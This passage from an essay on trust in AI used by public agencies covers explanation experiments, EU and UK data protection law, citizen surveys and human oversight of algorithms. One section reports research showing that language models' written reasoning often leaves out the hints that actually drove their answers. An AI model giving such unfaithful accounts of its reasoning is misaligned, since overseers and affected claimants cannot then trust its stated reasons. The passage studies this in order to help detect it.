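O'Neill's BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), explain why publishing more may not help. She holds that people should place their trust in those who deserve it, not simply trust more. To do so, they need evidence about a party's honesty and competence that they can understand and check for themselves. Openness only makes material available. An agency could publish its source code, a 200-page technical manual and every contract, and leave Dana no better able to judge whether it will pay her correctly. Transparency can even add to the confusion if nobody can tell what is reliable.

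O'Neill would not object to publishing the code, since experts could examine it on Dana's behalf. But they would then have to tell her what they found in a way she could follow and question. Communication must be intelligible and assessable, and a reassuring summary without evidence is not assessable.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave people one scenario about a denied visa, where officials have little discretion, and another about suspected welfare fraud, where they have more. He varied whether the algorithm was accessible and whether the decision came with an explanation. Explanation had a larger effect than accessibility on how trustworthy people found the decision, and it also partly raised trust in the human decision-maker. The effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

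In *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China. Explanation again increased trust, but access mattered too, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. The entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* in FORRT's database of repeated studies therefore lists the outcome as mixed.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) used a mock version of a system the Dutch police use. Its first experiment, with 717 participants, compared explanations of the procedure, explanations of the rationale, and both. Each increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 participants, tested specific instructions for getting the desired result. The study concludes that explanations of any form strengthen trust, and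 suggests that people may simply be responding to the government's effort to explain.

If an explanation raises trust whatever it contains, it does not help people place trust well, which is O'Neill's concern. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who merely believed they could get an explanation of an algorithm felt that they understood it, even if they never read the explanation, and that this could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A link labelled "How we decided" might have that effect on claimants who never click it.

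A better experiment would give some participants correct decisions and others wrong ones, with the same kinds of explanation. If an explanation raised trust in the correct decisions and lowered it in the wrong ones, it would meet O'Neill's standard. An agency could run this test on its own letters before sending them.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can produce a fluent explanation for any decision it drafts. Many models also write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

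To test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what led to its answer, researchers usually plant a hint in the prompt. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes 2023 experiments in which Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer or changed the order of multiple-choice options. The models' answers shifted, but their stated reasoning did not mention the cause. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

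Other findings are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier work in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only one kind of hint on one benchmark. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. On easier questions, a model may reach its answer early and then keep generating reasons for it. This is a concern for letters explaining routine benefit decisions, since most of those decisions are easy.

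Buying a larger model may not make its stated reasoning more faithful. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* says experiments by Lanham and colleagues showed that larger models are generally more faithful, whereas *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites the same work as evidence that they may be less faithful. Lanham and colleagues reported in 2023 that faithfulness fell on most tasks as models grew. The experiments do not give a failure rate for benefit decisions because they mostly used exam-style questions with planted clues.

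An agency can test a model's stated reasons itself by changing the facts of a case. Suppose a model drafts a refusal "because the claimant supplied no medical evidence". Staff add a discharge letter to a copy of the file and run it again. If the model still refuses, the missing evidence did not decide the case. They then change only the claimant's nationality in the original file. If the refusal turns into an approval, nationality mattered although the draft never mentioned it. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a formal version of the first check, which builds new cases from the factors a model called decisive and compares its behaviour with its stated reasons. Developers can also use the results to train more faithful models. But testers find only the hidden factors they think to change, and *Lie to Me* notes that models can appear faithful while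 leaving key factors out of their reasoning.

A model's stated reason can be a good legal justification even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its output. If an official reads the file and agrees that necessary medical evidence is missing, the refusal rests on the official's judgement. The agency goes wrong if it presents the model's text as an account of how the decision was made, or if nobody checks whether the stated reason would lead to the same result for other claimants. Lazar's answer about human officials also applies here. An agency can explain its evidence, rules and procedures without relying on the model's description of itself.

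### Rights under European and British data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Its forerunner in a 1995 directive, which Danaher quotes, had much the same wording. The right has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Benefit agencies mostly rely on the last exception. The article guarantees human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision under the first two exceptions, but leaves the safeguards for decisions authorised by law to the legislature. Under Article 15, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

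The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR seemed to exclude any score that a person considers before deciding. The EU Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no one to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making the decision and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

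Whether this covers Dana's 0.34 depends on how officials use the score. If they examine each file and approve many high-scoring claims, as happened to her, they probably don't draw strongly on the score. If they refuse nearly everyone above the threshold, a court might well find that the score was the decision. The agency could also argue that a short review does not affect anyone significantly, but that argument would be less convincing if the review delayed the rent money by a month.

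In February 2025 the same court decided what "meaningful information" includes. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation, in concise and intelligible form, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Dana's agency could do that in a sentence, by telling her that it would have approved her claim if the record had shown four payments instead of five.

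In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. A company could then automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal would change much less for public authorities, because it keeps the exception for decisions that a law authorises with safeguards.

Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that since 5 February 2026, a new Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. People are entitled to be told about such a decision, put their case, have a person intervene, and challenge the outcome. But these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences them.

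If Dana lived in Britain, she would therefore have these rights when software suspended her payment for a missed deadline, but not when an official refused her claim after looking at her score. Nor does Article 22C cover an asylum seeker whose interview the Home Office has summarised by machine, provided that the official's involvement is meaningful. Article 22C may give the fewest rights to information to people whose cases involve both a machine and a person, and who cannot tell how much each contributed. Huq argues that an older common-law duty on officials to make reasonable inquiries can fill part of this gap.

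### The case for keeping criteria secret

Agencies often refuse to explain how they select cases, because fraudsters could use the information. Britain's DWP, for example, keeps some of its criteria for benefit reviews confidential. Danaher reports that the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale dismissed the worry that people would game the system, citing a lack of credible evidence, but they were discussing credit scores. At least some people have probably adjusted a false claim to avoid a check.

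In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 1,200 contain honest mistakes and 300 are fraudulent. If the agency publishes its model's criteria, 100 fraudsters change their claims and escape detection, costing it 2,000 dollars each. But 250 honest claimants correct a common mistake, saving the agency 300 dollars each. The agency loses 200,000 dollars and saves 75,000, so secrecy is cheaper. If the honest mistakes cost 900 dollars each, publication would be cheaper. An agency that wants to keep its criteria secret should be able to produce such figures, at least for an auditor.

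The risk of disclosing a criterion also depends on what it is. A cheat gains little from knowing that the agency compares declared wages with employers' tax records, unless his employer is also willing to lie. But if he knows that it checks everyone who claims more than 400 dollars in travel costs, he can claim 399. The agency could publish the first criterion, keep the second confidential, and add random checks so that no claim is certain to escape scrutiny. Organised fraudsters may also work out the criteria by submitting many claims and seeing which ones go through, whereas an ordinary claimant can learn only from her own case.

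Lazar accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, but argues that an authority can then explain itself in private to the community's representatives. He compares this with an army, which owes its enemies no explanation but must still answer to elected politicians. The comparison fits welfare less well, because a claimant under suspicion also belongs to the community that authorised the agency. The Court of Justice adopted a similar approach in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Under both arrangements, Dana has to trust somebody else to look on her behalf, so it matters whether that person is independent and knows what to look for.

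Even if the agency keeps secret how it picks files for review, that does not justify hiding why it refuses a claim. Once an official has opened Dana's file, he can tell her that the wages exceed the limit without revealing what made the software flag her. If the score is his only reason for refusing her, the agency should either explain how the score came about or pay the claim.

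## What surveys and experiments show about citizens' trust

Researchers have asked thousands of people whether they trust public authorities that use AI, and the answers seem to conflict. People in one British experiment trusted the government more after reading that AI had sped up its work, but the average answer in a British survey leaned against giving AI even simple administrative tasks. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers asked different questions.

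### How researchers measure trust

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, 21 of them on public administration. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys and about 12 per cent on survey experiments. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about one paper in ten focused on trust. The reviewers warn that researchers often use "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, even though someone can think well of AI and not want to use it.

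The simplest tool is an attitude scale, on which people rate statements about the government or AI, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. If researchers keep the wording the same, they can compare countries or follow opinion over several years. But a scale doesn't show why people answered that way. Two people might both give an agency a 6, one because she has checked its calculations and the other because nothing has gone wrong yet.

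Vignette experiments can show causes. Researchers write several versions of a short description and randomly assign each participant one to read, so any average difference in the answers beyond chance must come from the differences between the versions. However, participants are responding to an office they have only imagined. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two systems whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters relative to the others. Someone who dislikes both systems still has to pick one, so the method can't show how many people would reject both.

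Researchers can also observe what people do, such as whether they follow advice or report a change in income. Observing behaviour comes closest to measuring trust as accepted vulnerability, but behaviour is ambiguous when people have no choice, as with Dana's logins. Stated trust and behaviour can differ, as they did in the cross-cultural study of AI moral advisers.

### More trust, less control

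Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured trust and the feeling of control separately. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a paid survey panel, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Everyone read three texts, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. Each text came in five versions, which the researchers assigned at random. One described human officials, and another described AI doing the work and the benefits it brought. The other three repeated the benefits and added a problem:

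- Dependency: the authority has lost the human expertise it would need to manage without AI.
- Contestability: people can hardly challenge the decisions.
- Assessability: nobody knows how the AI decides.

After each text, participants rated two statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements were that the government always acts in its citizens' best interests and that it makes quick and good decisions. Two more statements measured loss of control, for example that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect one's life.

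| Version | Trust, all texts | Trust, welfare text only | Loss of control, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 2.97 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 3.64 | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 2.73 | 5.43 |
| Benefits, little chance to challenge | 2.76 | 2.77 | 5.36 |
| Benefits, nobody knows how it decides | 2.66 | 2.57 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point, or about a third of a standard deviation, but people also felt less in control. When the text also described any of the three problems, trust fell to about half a point below its level for human officials. The share of people who scored above the midpoint on loss of control rose from 45 per cent with human officials to 82 per cent with the text about dependency. After reading about a problem, between 66 and 71 per cent wanted the state to use less AI.

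Wuttke and colleagues fear a "failure by success", in which governments gain trust from faster services and then lose it as people notice the drawbacks. This is a forecast, because they didn't track participants over time in their experiment.

The half-point gain also depends on how the texts described officials and AI. In the welfare text about human officials, applicants wait four to six weeks, officials overlook documents, and delays cause hardship. In the AI version, decisions take days and human bias disappears. People might not have trusted AI more if it had been described as just as slow. One of the two trust statements is also about quick decisions, which the AI texts had just described.

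The problem texts are also one-sided. They present the faults as facts, and the tax version of the contestability text calls the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No participants read a similar text about human officials whose decisions were hard to challenge. If such a text had lowered trust just as much, the cause would be the lack of a remedy, not the AI.

In the welfare case, the one closest to Dana's, only the text about decisions nobody could understand lowered trust by more than chance could easily explain. Wuttke and colleagues therefore overstate their trust results when they call their findings robust across all three policy areas. Among the texts about human officials, the welfare one already produced the lowest trust, so the AI was compared with a lower baseline there. The three problems did have large effects on perceived control in every area.

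### What people choose when they must choose

*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) examined how much people value human involvement in decisions compared with other features. In December 2019, 2,143 people in the UK took part in a conjoint experiment about imaginary systems for processing permits. Everyone saw five pairs of systems for work visas and chose one from each pair. About half also judged systems for parking permits based on where people lived, which left officials little discretion. The rest judged systems for permits based on need and caring responsibilities, which gave officials a lot of discretion.

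All the systems used AI. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system, averaged over the other features.

| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions correct instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
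| Cost of £1,000 instead of £10 | −20 | – | – |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Personal data not shared | – | +7 | +8 |
| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Official's share of the decision 75% instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

People chose the least accurate visa systems about 41 per cent of the time and the most accurate ones about 59 per cent, which is the 18-point difference in the first row. Visa systems gained only 4 points when officials had three-quarters of the decision instead of none. For parking permits, the gain was barely distinguishable from chance when there was little discretion and indistinguishable from it when there was much. Having officials make most of the decision also did little to reduce people's dislike of inaccurate or secretive systems.

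Horvath and colleagues report that when officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people preferred to limit the human share to a quarter. They base this on a 4-point gain that is significant only by a lenient test, so it is weak evidence that people distrust officials with discretion.

The importance of each feature also depends on the range the researchers gave it. The highest visa cost was a hundred times the lowest. If costs had varied only between £10 and £12, they would probably have mattered less than human involvement. The human share is also hard to picture, because a person applying for a permit deals with an official or a website and cannot recognise a system with "25% of the decision made by the computer algorithm".

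An appeal is much easier to imagine, and systems lost 9 to 12 points without one. This suggests that people care more about whether someone can correct a decision than about who makes it initially, although the descriptions didn't specify who would hear the appeal. When the same people rated how fair each system was, accuracy again had a large effect, removing the appeal mattered about as much as the highest cost, and the human share made almost no difference.

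### AI as an adviser to politicians and planners

Starke and Lünich (2020) studied AI in political decisions when there was little experimental work on the subject. They asked 572 people about three ways of making decisions in the European Union: politicians alone, an AI system alone, or politicians with the help of AI. Respondents thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They saw no difference in the quality of the procedure or the results between politicians alone and politicians with AI, but tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

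*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) used a similar design in Germany to ask 1,205 people about choosing sites for wind turbines. In the texts, either a citizens' council or an AI system proposed the sites, and a regional authority made the final decision. The AI system used data that included how far local residents accepted wind power. The survey ran in the summer of 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had put Germany's energy supply in doubt. Half of the texts presented energy as a matter of national security, but this framing had no measurable effect on the answers.

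On a five-point scale, people rated citizens' influence 0.23 points higher with the council than with AI, even though the AI system took account of citizens' views. Their ratings of the procedure differed by only 0.01 points, with a margin of error that allows a gap of at most about a tenth of a point. There was also no clear difference in whether people expected the process to achieve its goals or in whether they accepted the decision.

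But planning authorities don't routinely set up citizens' councils, so the human arrangement was more open to the public than usual. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might have been smaller if they had compared AI with ordinary planning. Some participants may also have missed the contrast between the two texts. Readers of the AI text rated the size of technology's role at about 3.6 out of 5 on average, and readers of the council text rated it at about 3.2.

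Opinions about wind power were a far better predictor of whether people accepted the decision than trust in AI or in politicians, and the best predictor of how people rated the procedure. Claimants who have just been paid may likewise think well of whatever process led to the payment, so an agency shouldn't treat their satisfaction as strong evidence that the process is good.

### Forty-three people at a kiosk

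*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real visit to a public office. Its 43 participants used a self-service kiosk for a low-stakes task, renewing an identity card, and a high-stakes one, applying for social housing. They dealt with AI alone, AI under human supervision, or a human advised by AI. The study used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine.

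The quantitative results showed no significant differences. In interviews, however, people said they valued human involvement, provided it was more than symbolic. They wanted a conversation before the decision to explain their circumstances, and another afterwards to make appealing easier.

Aljuneidi and colleagues conclude that standard measures have limits, but the small sample is a simpler explanation. With about 14 people per arrangement, their study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, three times the effect that AI's benefits had on trust in the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues.

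Interviews also have a weakness, because few people will tell a researcher in person that they would rather not deal with a human being. But interviews can reveal things that a questionnaire leaves out, such as the wish to explain oneself before the decision, which Horvath and colleagues did not include among the features people could choose.

### Why the answers differ

*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) compares the British survey whose respondents leaned against AI with answers from Japan. It covers 987 people in the UK and 2,157 in Japan, surveyed online in November 2024. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for AI in simple routine tasks was 2.72 in the UK and 3.08 in Japan. For complex tasks, the averages were 2.23 and 2.75. Pickering and colleagues describe citizens in both countries as relatively open to AI in routine administration,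 but this seems too favourable a description of the UK, where the average was below the midpoint.

The survey question may have lowered support because it introduced the topic as the use of AI "in politics" and gave no examples of simple or complex tasks. One respondent may have thought of booking appointments and another of assessing disabled people. The British participants in the vignette experiment read exactly how AI would shorten their wait. Wording may also explain why only about 15 per cent of people in a German national survey favoured AI in political decisions. Lünich and colleagues suggest that people reject the abstract idea but judge a definite plan more pragmatically.

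The two British studies also measured different things. A person can think the government should not use AI and still trust the government more when it pays her faster.

Attitudes also vary with the subject of the decision. According to Biały and colleagues, people tend to support AI that extends human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and are more sceptical when it replaces human judgement or threatens rights. Estimates by Wuttke and colleagues fit this pattern. They imply that, among people who had read about human officials, roughly 55 per cent wanted more AI after the welfare text, 45 per cent after the tax text and 32 per cent after the bail text. Support may have been lowest for bail because it involves a person's freedom. But the welfare text described people in urgent need waiting weeks for money, so the difference may come partly from how badly the human system performed in each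 text.

Higher stakes do not always make people want more human involvement. Horvath and colleagues found a slightly stronger preference for officials in visa decisions than in parking decisions. However, their participants were mostly judging a procedure that other people would go through, and visa applicants might have chosen differently.

People's responses also depend on how much they already trust the government. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, differences between the five versions of the text account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in trust scores, while stable differences between participants account for about 50 per cent. Participants who distrusted the government before reading the texts mostly still distrusted it afterwards.

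Pickering and colleagues likewise call trust in government a consistent predictor of support for AI. In Britain, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.13 points more support for AI in simple tasks. After accounting for how useful or frightening British respondents found AI, the figure fell to 0.06, and trust was no longer clearly linked to support for AI in complex tasks. Trust may still matter, because people who trust the government may believe it when it says AI is useful, in which case the second calculation leaves out part of trust's effect. A survey taken at a single point in time can't show whether this happens.

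Horvath and colleagues emphasise accuracy, whereas in the German survey by Wenzelburger and colleagues, trust in the organisation mattered far more than the algorithm's performance. Both findings can be right, because the same authority ran both systems in each pair that Horvath and colleagues showed, so people's trust in it had little chance of affecting their choice. Trust in the agency may determine whether people accept a system at all, while accuracy and cost determine which version they prefer.

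### Trust after a real failure

Most of these studies are about imagined systems, so they can't show how a scandal like Robodebt affects trust. Pickering and colleagues mention two real controversies. Britain withdrew an algorithm for grading school exams in 2020 after a public outcry, and Dutch authorities suspended automated systems for detecting welfare fraud after legal challenges. These reversals show that opposition can stop a system, but not how far trust fell, in whom, or for how long.

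A loss of trust among the victims alone would be hard to detect in a national survey. Robodebt affected about 433,000 people, or roughly 2 per cent of Australian adults, so a typical sample of 1,200 would include about 26 of them. If each lost three points of trust on a seven-point scale, the national average would fall by less than 0.07, which is within the usual sampling error. The Dutch childcare benefits affair affected nearly 35,000 parents, so a Dutch sample of 1,200 would include only about three of them.

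A survey could detect a loss of trust among the many people who only heard about a scandal, but the timing makes that loss hard to attribute to the scandal. The Australian government announced the end of Robodebt in May 2020 and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021, both during the Covid-19 pandemic. Any change in national trust around those dates also reflects lockdowns and other political news.

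Researchers could do better with a panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly. Suppose average trust falls from 4.0 to 2.4 among people who received a debt notice and from 4.0 to 3.5 among other benefit recipients. The pandemic and the news presumably affected both groups, so the researchers would subtract the second fall from the first and attribute the remaining 1.1 points to the notice. This estimate would still leave out any trust that both groups lost because of the scandal. The method also works only if somebody surveyed both groups before the debt notices went out.

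An agency can gather evidence of this kind without waiting for a scandal. Dana's agency sends claims to review if they score above 0.30. People who score 0.29 are almost the same as people who score 0.31, but only those at 0.31 go through a review. If researchers surveyed 200 people just above the threshold and 200 just below it, they could usually detect a difference in trust of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. They could also see whether people who had been through a review became less willing to report changes in their circumstances, as Dana might be about her bad back.

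Such a study would measure the effect of the whole review, including the official's politeness, not just the software. Independent researchers should ask the questions, because some claimants will hesitate to tell the agency they distrust it when it pays their rent.

### What the answers can tell a designer

Survey answers can help an agency decide what to build. The permit experiment suggests that a working appeals process would increase acceptance more than giving officials a larger role in the first decision. The kiosk interviews suggest that people should be able to explain their situation before the decision. Both ideas are worth testing with real claimants.

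However, participants' answers can't show whether a system deserves trust. Participants in the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues couldn't check whether applications took days instead of weeks. A description alone raised their trust by half a point, and an agency could publish the same description of a system that doesn't work. Pickering and colleagues cite a similar result from Japan, where people trusted government chatbots more when the authorities explained the chatbots' benefits.

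The drops in trust are more reassuring, because they show that people respond sensibly to bad news. Those who read that they could hardly challenge a decision trusted the government less. If trust in Dana's agency fell after a newspaper exposed its broken appeals procedure, the low trust would be deserved, and the agency should repair the procedure instead of running a campaign about faster payments.

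An average can also hide distrust among the people with the best reasons for it. If 95 of 100 claimants rate the agency 6, and the five whose rent money it wrongly stopped rate it 1, the average is still 5.75. An online survey may not even reach those five. Pickering and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may be more comfortable with digital technology than other people. Yet claimants without internet access probably struggle most with an agency that no longer accepts paper forms.

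An approval rating therefore cannot show that a system deserves trust, and it becomes even less informative if managers treat it as a target. It is more useful when compared with an audit. If auditors find many errors but approval is high, people are trusting a system they should be checking, and the agency needs to tell them so. If auditors find few errors but approval is low, claimants may remember an old scandal or know about a problem the auditors never examined, such as a telephone line that nobody answers.

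## Officials who decide on a system's advice

The official who opened Dana's file had to decide how much weight to give her risk score, and Dana had to trust him to judge her claim fairly. He was therefore a trustor in relation to the system and a trustee in relation to Dana. If he refused everyone the model flagged, he would never make the judgement Dana trusted him to make. If he ignored the model altogether, he might miss errors that the score would have led him to look for.

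Dana cannot tell which kind of official she has. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article on the psychology of oversight, reports strong evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when a person takes part, but much weaker evidence that the person reduces the risks. Even an overseer with no power to change a decision can make a system seem more trustworthy, so an official's signature on a letter may lead people to trust it without good reason.

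### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. The official makes an error of commission if he turns Dana down because of her score although her payslips are in order, and an error of omission if he overlooks a faulty claim because the software did not flag it.

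Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if the system is right more often than the person using it. An official who sees three mistaken flags in one morning might stop looking at the system's scores.

Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with checkable answers, such as flying an aircraft or diagnosing a patient, and algorithm aversion in forecasts, such as predicting which students will do well. Complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on a system, while accountability for their decisions makes them more careful. An official with fifteen minutes for each file therefore works in conditions that favour automation bias.

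Selective adherence means following advice when it matches a stereotype and discounting it when it does not. An official who suspects foreigners of cheating might accept a high fraud-risk score for a foreign claimant but double-check the same score for a citizen. This would bias the official's decisions even if the scores were unbiased.

### Experiments on officials

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

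In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

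The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal. It again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways, or may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

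These results are only partly reassuring about automation bias. The experiments show that people did not defer more to a machine's advice than to an expert's, but both groups could still have deferred too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may come to defer more as they get used to AI.

*'Just like I thought'* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these might well reject a bad recommendation, but they would also reject a good one that went against a prejudice, so a fair model would do little to correct their prejudices.

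### Overseers outside government

The most recent studies of people overseeing AI were mostly done outside government. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. With the existing display, users missed small errors that had large consequences. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. If a benefit agency asked its officials whether a new screen helped them, they would probably say it did, even if their decisions were no more accurate.

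The job itself can also be a problem. Faas, Langer and Baum (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who supervised an AI learning assistant for three months. They describe oversight as a demanding and often poor-quality job, and found that interface design could improve only parts of it. The sample is too small to estimate how many errors overseers miss, but an agency that makes checking tedious may struggle to keep the people who are good at it.

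### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. His argument against all three approaches runs roughly as follows:

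1. Oversight rules permit governments to use risky algorithms on the assumption that a person will detect and correct the errors.
2. The rules protect the public only if that assumption is true.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. So the rules do not reliably protect the public.
5. They nevertheless make flawed systems look safe, and they shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

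As evidence for the third premise, Green cites London police officers who believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often override recommendations to release defendants, and in some places they have been harsher to black defendants than to white ones with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

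Some of this evidence depends on what counts as an error. A judge who detains someone the algorithm would release may be considering facts that the score leaves out. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about child protection, where risk is only one reason to investigate a family. But such considerations can hardly excuse judges who treat defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

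A case in Detroit illustrates the fifth premise. Police there arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and his commander were disciplined, although neither had decided to buy the system and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

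Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which in 2016 allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, since a score that never changes a sentence is useless. This criticism is a little unfair, because the court was describing only Loomis's sentence. Green argues more convincingly that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have examined the tool instead of relying on judges to notice its mistakes.

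### When staff corrected the score

The best evidence against Green's third premise comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

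A technical fault then fed the model wrong data, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent for investigation nearly 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest, which suggests that staff were right to worry.

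The officials were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the reports the software had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66 per cent of all reports marked as mandatory. Some of the wrongly marked families may have needed a visit for reasons the score did not cover.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped: staff could still hear the call and look up the original records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Dana's official caught the fifth payday in much the same way, by asking for payslips that the software had never seen. The advantage of experience will disappear as those staff retire. Correct records help staff catch a wrong input, but not a bias that the model learned from those same records.

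Green mentions the Allegheny study as an exception. It shows that officials can correct a system when they have independent evidence and enough time, so his third premise is too strong as a claim about what people can do. But most of the rules he reviewed guarantee officials neither the evidence nor the time, so his criticism of the rules still holds.

### How good an overseer has to be

Agencies often adopt a system because it is more accurate than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. In-Mind gives the hypothetical example of a hospital whose AI is right in 90 per cent of cases and whose doctors are right in 80 per cent, and raises the question of how often the doctors would recognise the AI's errors.

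Suppose a benefit system makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right. An official who corrects 60 of the 100 errors but overturns 45 correct recommendations raises the number of right decisions to 915. If he overturns 90 correct ones instead, the number falls to 870. He improves accuracy only if he is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the system is right 98 per cent of the time, he would have to be more than 49 times as likely.

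Accuracy may be the wrong goal, however. If all 1,000 recommendations were refusals, the second official would approve support for 60 families who were entitled to it and 90 who were not. Many people would accept that trade-off, because losing rent money harms a family more than overpaying harms an agency. Experiments in which a person and an AI together are less accurate than the AI alone therefore do not settle whether the person should stay.

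People who plan these systems sometimes have to guess how well reviewers will do. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation for America's food-aid programme, assumes that 80 per cent of the AI's flags are real errors and that human reviewers correct 80 per cent of those. Reviewers would then correct 64 errors for every 100 flags, or 40 if they corrected only half the real errors. The assumption is reasonable for a simulation, but an agency would need to measure its own reviewers' correction rate before counting on the savings.

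### Testing oversight before a system goes live

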